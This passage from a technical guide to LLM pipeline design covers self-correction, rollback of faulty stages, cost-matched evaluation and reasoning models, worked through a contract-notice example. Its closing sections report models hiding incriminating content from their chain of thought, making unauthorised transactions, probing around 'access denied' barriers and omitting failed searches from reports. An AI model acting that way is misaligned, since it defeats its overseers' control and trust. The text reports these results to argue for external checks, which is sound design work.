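A check is weakest when the model that produced the result does the checking in the same context, with no new information. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. It has had a poor reputation since 2023, when a study by Huang and others found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. Some earlier successes with self-correction had depended on telling the model whether its answer was right.

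Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. They had five models answer and then revise their answers without outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which involve finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

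When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. It had initially answered only 35% correctly, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the test, gained about one point on the same set. Across 23 kinds of reasoning question, self-correction tended to help more when an answer was easier to verify.

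<br>

These results are less useful for pipelines than they seem. When an answer is easy to verify, a program can often check it, as it could for every SAT problem. Stav and colleagues also compared two or three calls with one, so a second independent attempt might have produced some of the same gain.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction with or without outside information, though the gains are more stable with it. By contrast, Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that DeepSeek corrected only 16.7% of its own errors on school mathematics problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. But DeepSeek answered 94% of the 500 problems correctly, leaving only about 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

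### Returning to the earliest faulty stage

Finding an error is of little use if the pipeline keeps building on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence of the error appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

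Even when an agent or a tool noticed a problem, no response fully removed the false belief. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief, and the same problem returned in another form. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often recovery works. It does show what a repair has to do:

1. Before each commitment, save the stage's input, prompt and output, along with the remaining candidates.
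2. When a check fails, find the earliest saved result that conflicts with the evidence.
3. Restore the state from before that stage, and leave the faulty result and everything derived from it out of the context.
4. Add the new evidence with its source, and change whatever caused the error.
5. Run the later stages again, and repeat the checks that passed before, as AlphaCodium does with its test anchors.

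The fourth step matters because restoring a saved state can repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that a restore alone would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, which a restore would not have changed. If the contract pipeline missed page 52 in its first stage, the same search may miss it again. The designer could instead have the model search ten pages at a time.

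Often it isn't obvious which result was faulty. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a method called Loci for conversations in which an assistant misunderstands a user and discovers this only when the user rejects a proposal. Loci goes through everything the user might have meant and works out which of the assistant's earlier conclusions would have excluded each possibility. The score of conclusion i is

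c_i = Σ b(x) × [1 − l_i(x)]

where b(x) is the probability of possibility x after the rejection, and l_i(x) is 1 if conclusion i allows x and 0 if it excludes it. A high score means that the conclusion excludes likely possibilities.

Suppose a lawyer has rejected the posting reading of the contract, which leaves receipt and acknowledgement. The pipeline had stored three conclusions, and the designer thinks each is 90% likely to be correct. A simple version of the calculation gives each possibility equal weight, then multiplies that weight by 0.9 for every conclusion that allows that possibility and by 0.1 for every conclusion that excludes it.

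| Stored conclusion | Allows receipt? | Allows acknowledgement? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ninety days run from sending | No | No | 1.0 |
| The supplier need not acknowledge a notice | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Page 52 covers only letters about orders | No | Yes | 0.5 |

Receipt and acknowledgement each have a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so each has a probability of 0.5. Loci removes conclusions with high scores, checks those with middling scores and keeps those with low scores. Here the pipeline would delete the first conclusion and check the other two against the contract, which would show that the third is wrong.

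Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and sometimes misinterpreted the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 8.1 more exchanges on average to reach the right one. Checking every suspect conclusion took 12.0, deleting them without checking took 11.1, and starting again took 41.8. When the Llama model picked the conclusions to check, recovery took longer than when Loci picked them, perhaps because the original misunderstanding also affected its choices.

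Starting again was less wasteful in dialogues about bookings such as hotels, where it took 3.2 exchanges and Loci took 2.6. Deleting suspect information without checking it took even fewer, because the assistant could easily ask for it again. A short pipeline is closer to this case, since rerunning a stage usually takes little computing. If two stored results are equally suspect, the program can discard both and rerun their stages. Loci also needs a complete list of possibilities. Every check in these tests gave a reliable answer, but a model call reading the contract may not.

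Telling the model where an error is may be less effective than deleting the error. Li found that hints about location made all three models tested worse at correcting themselves, although Morosini and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models could often fix an error once told where it was.

### Actions that wait for a final check

Restoring a saved state undoes only what happened inside the pipeline. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a case in which an agent transfers money and the surrounding software then restores the state from before the transfer. When the agent tries again, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveys guarantees that such an action happens only once. One precaution is to have the program, not the model, create the reference number and store it outside the saved state,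 so that every retry uses the same one.

Some actions should therefore wait until every earlier stage has passed its checks:

- sending a letter, message or order to someone outside the firm
- paying money or accepting contract terms
- deleting or overwriting data, especially the sources that a later check would need
- changing accounts, permissions or records that other people use
- publishing a result

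For less serious actions, a stronger model can do the final check. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model chose each action in simulated household tasks, and a larger one took over when the small model's token probabilities showed high uncertainty. Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of the tasks alone, GPT-5.2 completed 78.3% alone, and the two together completed 80.8%. But handing decisions to GPT-5.2 at random, at about the same planned rate, achieved 77.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the larger model at all, and uncertainty was only a modest guide to when it was needed.

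An action that can't be undone needs a check even when the model appears certain. Before the firm sends a letter ending the contract, a person should see the exact letter, the recipient, the date the contract would end, the resulting fee, and the quotation from page 52. The program should then send that version without another model call, because a model that rewrites the letter could change what the person approved.

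## Testing whether the pipeline makes fewer errors

Checks between stages catch errors in a single run. To find out whether the whole pipeline makes fewer errors than a simpler system, a designer has to run both on the same set of questions with known answers. For the contract pipeline, these could be 400 questions that lawyers have already answered about old contracts. Four versions of the system answer every question.

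| Version | What happens | What a comparison with the pipeline shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | The model answers at once | Whether the pipeline beats the cheapest option |
| Direct prompt with reasoning | The model reasons in writing, then answers | Whether separate calls add anything to a chain of thought |
| Repeated direct attempts | The program sends the better of those two prompts several times, at the pipeline's total cost, and takes the most common answer | Whether stages use the money better than repetition does |
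| Pipeline | The model works through the five stages | |

All four versions need the same model. Xing and colleagues report that their staged system beat ChatGPT-3.5 by 34.3% on a measure of how closely code resembles a reference program. But they had trained their system's small model on the stages, while ChatGPT-3.5 wrote its code in one step without that training, so the lead could come from the training, the stages or both. The versions also need the same tools. If the pipeline can call a date calculator, the direct prompts should have one too.

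### Matching the cost

The comparison with repeated attempts matters most. A pipeline makes the model write more text, which often raises accuracy by itself, so it may beat a single direct answer only because it makes more calls.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model calls take on roles and read each other's output. These systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the system was compared with a vote over several independent answers. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer had been small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion of leads that disappear may be lower in the wider literature.

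*PACE* also gives a rule for matching costs. To support a claim that it is better, the pipeline must beat repeated attempts that cost at least as much, since beating cheaper ones leaves the question open. The claim can be rejected if repeated attempts that cost no more than the pipeline do at least as well.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) builds the comparison efficiently by reusing one pool of answers. The model answers each question 16 times, and the program repeatedly draws groups of one to 16 answers from this pool and takes the most common answer in each group. The designer can then plot average accuracy against average compute for each group size and read off the accuracy at the amount of compute the pipeline uses.

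The designer has to decide in advance how to measure resource use, because the choice can change the result. Suppose the contract has 40,000 tokens and a direct attempt writes 1,000 more, while the pipeline reads 50,000 tokens in all and writes 4,000. The pipeline then uses as much as four direct attempts if only written tokens count, but only about 1.3 if all tokens count equally. If a written token costs five times as much as a read token, the pipeline costs as much as about 1.6 direct attempts. Money is usually the fairest measure for a firm. On that measure, two direct attempts are enough to test a claim that the pipeline is better, and the program can abstain when the two disagree.

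### Results at equal budgets

Repeated sampling is hard to beat. Mirzaei tested seven methods, including planning first, self-criticism and debate between copies of the model, on small Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two mathematics collections. In 36 comparisons with equal numbers of generated tokens, no method reliably beat repeated sampling, and ten results were reliably worse. With 150 questions per collection, the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about five points. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 23 models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests but did not beat a vote over nine independent answers on any.

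In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required connecting several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and the multi-agent designs 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best multi-agent design came within 0.3 points of the single model. Most of the multi-agent designs did better than the single model with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

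In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design their own teams of agents. The systems mostly scored lower than a vote over five answers and cost up to ten times as much. On a set of very hard mathematics questions, one system raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2%, but it cost $1,288 to run, compared with $116 for the vote. By the *PACE* rule, this result doesn't establish whether the design or the extra spending raised the score.

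Adding stages can also make results much worse. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 200 competition mathematics problems to a four-stage pipeline whose first stage listed each problem's quantities and question. Each later stage read only the previous stage's output in one version, and could also read the original problem in the other.

| Model | One call | Four stages, previous output only | Four stages, problem visible |
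|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 15.0% | 55.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 45.0% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% |

On a second set of problems, showing the later stages a copy of the problem with nearly every word blanked out recovered no accuracy, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from the longer prompt. The wording of one stage's instructions also mattered. In a three-stage pipeline, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points of accuracy when one stage passed on a list of the quantities, but only 7.0 points when the instructions told it to include "every relationship stated between them". If only one stage can reread the problem, it should be the one after the information is lost. For gemma-3-12B, this recovered 23.5 points, while showing the problem to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

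A companion paper, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that a four-stage pipeline scored 12.5 to 31.7 points lower than a single call on three of four models. A three-stage version scored about the same as a single call on all four. The problems were short enough to fit easily into one prompt, so the results are weaker evidence about how a pipeline would perform on a 60-page contract.

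*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single customer service agent with a team of a planner, a database agent and a policy adviser in about 7,950 simulated conversations. With a limit on the tokens the team could write, it scored 28 points lower on average. Without the limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, and it more often ran out of tokens or failed to act. Some of this may be because the team was poorly built. The planner never received the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the changes it was told to make exactly as instructed.

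The best result for a pipeline comes from Jwalapuram and colleagues, who designed one by hand for questions about investors' trades. One agent extracted the relevant prices and dates from long tables, another calculated profits, and an ordinary program compared the investors. GPT-5 answered 57.0% of the 588 questions correctly with a five-answer vote, which cost $478, and 96.5% with the pipeline, which cost $555. GPT-4o barely improved because it still made errors in finding and calculating the figures. The task resembles the contract question, but the researchers designed it to suit a pipeline, and some of the gain may come from using a program for the final comparison.

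*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that using several agents instead of one improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. It compared 260 combinations of model, task and design, with equal limits on the number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its agents could search different sources in parallel. On a crafting game in which each move depends on the last, independent agents lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%. Some teams created unnecessary subtasks, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

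Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect losses. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the message that the next stage receives. Since M comes only from C, information theory gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. But the inequality assumes a reader that uses all of C perfectly. As *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out, the proofs that favour a single agent assume that its accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills up. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential pipeline beat the single model. Stages are therefore most likely to help with the contract if the model has trouble using 60 pages at once, and the designer can measure this by giving it the three relevant passages directly.

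### Scoring 400 contract questions

Accuracy alone can't show whether a pipeline makes fewer errors, because an abstention lowers accuracy without being an error. The designer should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare the versions question by question. In this invented result, the better of the two direct prompts never abstains.

| | Pipeline right | Pipeline wrong | Pipeline abstained | Total |
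|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 288 | 20 | 12 | 320 |
| Direct wrong | 22 | 36 | 22 | 80 |
| Total | 310 | 56 | 34 | 400 |

The pipeline has 56 wrong answers and the direct prompt 80. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference, using only the questions that exactly one version got wrong. The direct prompt alone was wrong on 44 (22 + 22) and the pipeline alone on 20, so the statistic is

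(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 576/64 = 9.0

If the two versions were equally likely to make errors, a difference this large would occur about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003). With 100 questions and the same proportions, the counts would be 11 and 5 and p would be about 0.13, so a small test could easily miss the improvement. In one of Tran and Kiela's published comparisons, only the single model was right on 124 questions and only the sequential pipeline on 72. The same formula gives a statistic of 13.8 and a p of about 0.0002 for those counts.

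The calculation treats the questions as independent. If the 400 questions come from 40 contracts, one misread clause can make several answers wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Results also vary between runs. When Bu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at temperature zero, up to four results in 120 changed.

Whether the pipeline is better depends on the cost of an error. With the penalty of 3 introduced earlier for questions that invite guessing, the scores are:

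- direct prompt: 320 − 3 × 80 = 80
- pipeline: 310 − 3 × 56 = 142

The pipeline scores 62 points higher despite getting fewer questions right. With no penalty, it would score 10 points lower, and the two would tie at a penalty of about 0.42.

In the table, 8 of the 62 points come from changed answers. The pipeline corrected 22 wrong answers but spoiled 20 right ones, a net gain of two answers at 4 points each. The other 54 points come from abstaining, which avoided 22 errors worth 3 points each but gave up 12 right answers worth 1 point each. The pipeline is therefore hardly better at answering questions, and most of its gain comes from good selection of which ones to skip.

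A much simpler system might do equally well. For example, a program that asks the direct question twice and abstains when the answers differ might get 290 right and 50 wrong, and abstain on 60. Its score would be 290 − 150 = 140, almost the same as the pipeline's. A designer who compared the pipeline only with a single direct answer would credit the stages with a gain that two direct calls could provide.

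### Changing one design rule at a time

If the pipeline beats the repeated attempts, the next step is to find out which parts are responsible by running ablations, tests that each remove or change one part and keep the rest. Ridnik and colleagues did not publish ablations for AlphaCodium's design rules. Four ablations cover the main rules for the contract.

| Change | If wrong answers increase | If nothing changes |
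|---|---|---|
| Run the same stages in another order that their dependencies allow | The original order prevents errors | Order doesn't matter here, so the cheapest one will do |
| Keep one reading of the contract instead of three | The first reading is often wrong, and the checker can find a better one | The first reading is usually right, or the checker can't improve on it |
| Ask for the verdict before the findings in the last stage | The model commits before it has used the evidence | The model works out the verdict before it writes anything |
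| Remove the checker | The checker catches real errors | The checker rarely rejects anything, or later stages catch the same errors |

An ablation may also show no change because the test had too few questions. Two parts may also compensate for each other, so if removing either makes no difference, the designer should try removing both before concluding that neither is needed. Each ablation should use the same amount of compute. For example, dropping two readings saves several calls, which the program could use for more checks of the remaining one.

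Some ablations need no new model output. Mirzaei had a model pick the best of eight answers, then took the most common of the same eight answers instead. On competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% when it picked the answer and 69.3% when the most common answer was used. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference (71.3% against 72.7%) could be due to chance.

To test whether later stages use an earlier result, a designer can also replace that result with one from another question. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi swapped the messages this way in a debate between copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.7% with the real messages, so the content of the messages had little effect on accuracy.

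Planting an error shows whether the pipeline can recover from one. In their companion paper, Bu and colleagues put a wrong value into the first stage's output. The four-stage pipeline with Qwen3-14B kept only 37% of its normal accuracy, but it kept 76% when the next stage could also read the original problem. For the contract, the designer could delete the page 52 passage from the first stage's output and count how often the pipeline finds it again, abstains or wrongly answers "yes".

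### Faults that can spoil the test

If the designer rewrites a stage until the score on the 400 questions improves, the score partly measures how well the prompts fit those questions. The designer should tune on other contracts, spend as much effort on the direct prompts as on the stages, and run the final test once. Bu and colleagues sealed their predictions about which stage would lose accuracy before running two new pipelines, and the results led them to reject the rule behind those predictions.

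**The grader can make the same mistake as the pipeline.** If the model grading the answers also counts the ninety days from posting, it will mark a wrong "yes" as right. A program can compare each verdict with the lawyers' answer instead. If a free-text answer needs a model as grader, the grader's prompt should at least include the known answer, as in Tran and Kiela's experiments. The grader also needs a test. Mirzaei gave an automatic grader 1,819 known right answers in six formats each, and it accepted all of them.

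A part of the pipeline can stop working without affecting final accuracy much, so the designer should also record how often each stage changes, rejects or loses something. Mirzaei found that Reflexion, a method in which a model retries answers that it judges wrong, never retried on the smallest model, because the model judged every answer right. Tran and Kiela examined the 124 questions that only the single model got right. In 23 of them, the sequential pipeline had found the right answer during its reasoning but left it out of its final reply. A right verdict can also come with a false explanation, so a person should check the quotations and steps in a sample of right answers.

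A current model may have read an old benchmark and its answers during training, which can raise the score of every version of the pipeline and hide the differences between them. Jwalapuram and colleagues avoided this by generating new questions from share prices. Tran and Kiela had a model rephrase their questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. They take this as a sign of memorisation, but memorisation should make the original wording easier, so the new wording may have been clearer. For contracts, the designer can write two versions of each test document, one in which notice counts from receipt and one in which it counts from posting. A model that relies on what contracts usually contain will get one of the two wrong.

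## When a reasoning model makes the stages unnecessary

A pipeline that outperforms the direct prompt today may do worse than it after the next model release. Designers write stages by hand to make a model split a problem, consider alternatives and check its results. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can teach it to do the same things within its own chain of thought. Adding a stage then makes the pipeline more expensive to run, and may make the model follow a worse procedure than the one it learned.

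### o1-ioi and o3

The best-known evidence for this argument comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares two systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth a total of 600 points. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

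One system, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. It relied on a pipeline that people had designed:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and sample 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, along with validators that reject invalid inputs.
3. Group the programs that print the same outputs on every test input.
4. Rank the groups by a learned score and by their results on the public and generated tests.
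5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, about average for the contestants. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156, so the selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The pool therefore contained many good programs that the pipeline failed to pick out.

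The other system was o3, a later model with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem from a single prompt that contained the whole problem, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This much simpler method scored 395.64. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs, even though nobody had built that check into a pipeline.

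The comparison shows that a better model with a simple pipeline can beat an older model with an elaborate one. The elaborate pipeline might also have helped o3, but OpenAI did not report that combination. Even with the simple pipeline, o3 used more than a single call, since it could run code and had a thousand attempts at each problem.

On the contest website Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 by itself, 2092 with a filter that rejected programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection method. Most of the older pipeline's gain, 285 of 407 points, came from the simple filter. The newer o3 reached 2724.

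### Systems that still gain from outside structure

Later contest systems still gained a lot from work outside the model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) introduced GenCluster in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. It groups programs as o1-ioi did but ranks the groups by a tournament. In each match, the model compares programs from two groups and picks the better one, and each group has ten matches. They tested GenCluster on the 2025 IOI with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 5,000 programs per subtask. Every row below uses the same pool of programs.

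| How the system chose its 50 submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agreed most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| GenCluster's tournament | 446.75 |

The tournament scored almost 147 points more than random selection and passed the gold threshold of 438.3, though only by eight points and in a single run. Voting helped little, probably because correct programs were rare on the hard subtasks. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, which resembles the rule that worked for o3, did worse than choosing at random, so a simple rule that suits one model may fail on another. The system also needed a lot of compute, using about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again to rank them.

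Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured the contributions of training and structure separately. They trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on contest problems and ran them in a pipeline called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, the software submits ten that differ from one another, and the next round's prompt includes their scores and a few of the earlier programs. These are the results on the 2025 IOI:

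| Set-up | Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) | Ultra-CC (550 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on contest problems | 291 | 304 |
| One round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| Five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Training added 161 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one, while GenCorrect added 177 and 198. Much of GenCorrect's gain comes from the number of attempts. When each model wrote 200 independent programs per problem, with no limit on submissions, the best scores were 461 for Nano-CC and 505 for Ultra-CC, almost the same as after five rounds. The feedback mainly allowed the system to reach those scores within 50 submissions.

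The feedback also has to be informative. In the ICPC, a university contest where a submission either passes or fails, five rounds raised the average number of solved problems only from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC. The contract question comes with even less feedback, since no grader scores a first answer and lets the pipeline try again.

An adapted version of Ultra-CC attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the contestants' time and submission limits but with up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535.4, above the best human score of 498.27. The adaptations included more programs in the last round and a new way of selecting among them. In five later runs, the standard pipeline averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adaptations may not have improved the score.

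o1-ioi and GenCluster had a hand-built stage that split each problem into subtasks. With o3 and GenCorrect, the model received the whole problem and chose what to work on, which took far fewer programs. Both still used sampling and outside tests. Newer models also need less help to reach a given score. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.2 averaged 396 points (66.0%) on the 2025 IOI with one program per problem, while gpt-oss-120b scored 300 with 50 random submissions from its pool.

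These contests are evidence mainly about tasks with an automatic test. On other tasks, a reasoning model can still benefit from well-chosen stages, as GPT-5 did on the questions about investors' trades.

### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

A model that miscounts the ninety days can correct itself. It has the date and the rules of arithmetic, so it can count a second way and compare the results. But it cannot infer the rule on page 52 from the rest of the contract.

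The paired test contracts suggested earlier differ only in whether notice counts from receipt or from posting. If the first stage misses the page with that clause, the model reads the same text for both contracts, so its answers have the same probabilities however long it reasons. If it always answers yes or no, it averages 50% accuracy across the pair, because saying "no" with probability r makes it right with probability r on one contract and 1 − r on the other. To do better, it has to fetch the page or abstain.

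A fact that the model learned in training but can't easily recall falls between these cases. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps with such facts even when a question needs no logical steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Some of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off.

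The related facts a model recalls can also be false and lead it to a wrong answer. On those questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact the checker found in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts passed a web-search check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. Checking intermediate facts can therefore modestly improve a reasoning model's accuracy.

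Sometimes a model can state the relevant facts but fails to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two answers and tested the decisive facts separately. In about 61% of the wrong choices by a Claude model on a low setting, the model answered both separate questions correctly. Asking for the facts one at a time, and then for the choice, could plausibly fix this error, while a search tool may not help.

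### Current hallucination rates

Reasoning models make fewer factual errors from memory than they did a year ago, but they still make many. The AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs it.

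By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 9 for each error, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per hundred questions, while a program that always abstained would score 0.

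The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate indicates that a model avoids guessing, but it is a poor measure of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

Whether reasoning itself causes factual errors is unsettled. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. But giving a model more room to reason did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B did better on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no matched comparison in which a method that improved reasoning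 made a model less reliable on facts.

Search makes a large difference when the answer isn't in the model's training data. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from after the models' training, with "not enough information" as an answer option.

| Model | Right without search | Wrong without search | Right with search | Wrong with search |
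|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 7% | 83% | 1% |

Both are small models from 2025, and the multiple-choice format lets a model guess some answers. Still, search more than doubled the number of right answers and removed most of the wrong ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) likewise found that, in five Qwen3 models, web search generally improved the detection and correction of hallucinations more than reasoning did.

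A search tool helps only if the model uses it. Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched, but it didn't search for the other 152. Its prompt discouraged unnecessary searches, which may be part of the reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were worse at deciding whether to search when a question contained no hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent". The manager's question contains no hint that the answer depends on a passage about correspondence, so the program should always run the search for notice rules instead of leaving the decision to the model.

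The program should also confirm that the search worked, because the model may not report a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out of its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Questions that still need splitting when reasoning is off

Designers may switch reasoning off to save time and money, but they then need to split questions again. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off, using questions that chain several facts. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" chains two, since the model has to identify the director and then recall a birth year.

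The researchers first confirmed that each model knew every fact a question required. Relying on memory, the three models they examined most closely (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions and at most 12% of those with four or more facts. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant ones, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three facts. Accuracy fell on questions with more facts. Kimi's was 81% with four facts and 29% with six.

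Smaller models fail on simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models of up to 8 billion parameters the birth years of three people and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of those three. When asked directly for the birth year of one of these other people, most models did little better than guessing among the three years. Asking first who shared that person's birth year would split the problem into two one-step questions.

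Once the passages are in the prompt, the contract question has about three dependent steps. That is close to the number at which accuracy starts to fall, and interpreting a clause is harder than following a stated fact. The pipeline should therefore keep separate stages for the starting event, the deadline and the verdict when reasoning is off, but one call may handle all three when it is on.

### What outside stages still offer

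The fresh context of a separate call matters less for thinking models, which resisted self-conditioning, but it still keeps a checker from seeing the answer it is checking. However, a separate call also loses earlier context. OpenAI acknowledges that when its coding tool Codex summarised a long session, each summary could omit why a fix had failed or how a component worked. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and search the earlier text, much as a pipeline can keep the original passages.

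Checks built into the surrounding program also run every time, whereas a model may skip its own. o3, for example, often tested its programs against slow but simple ones, but it wasn't guaranteed to. A date calculator takes almost no compute, so it is worth running even if the model rarely gets dates wrong.

A person can inspect the output of a stage, such as a quotation from a contract with its page number. The quotation doesn't prove that the model used it, but a reader can check it against the contract. A model's chain of thought is a less dependable record. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought reveals, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

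The strongest reason to keep structure outside the model is that it can stop an action. OpenAI tested models on workplace tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes, with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
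| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made less difference with the better model, but neither eliminated unauthorised transactions. An error message may not stop a model either. In another OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a barrier such as "access denied" in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the contract, the program should hold the password to the firm's email account, so that the model cannot send the letter before a person approves it.

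The designer has to weigh these benefits against the delay and the cost of the calls. Five 20-second stages run one after another make the manager wait 100 seconds. But stages can save money elsewhere, as when MAI-DxO's panel ordered cheaper tests than o3 did alone.

### Deciding which stages to keep

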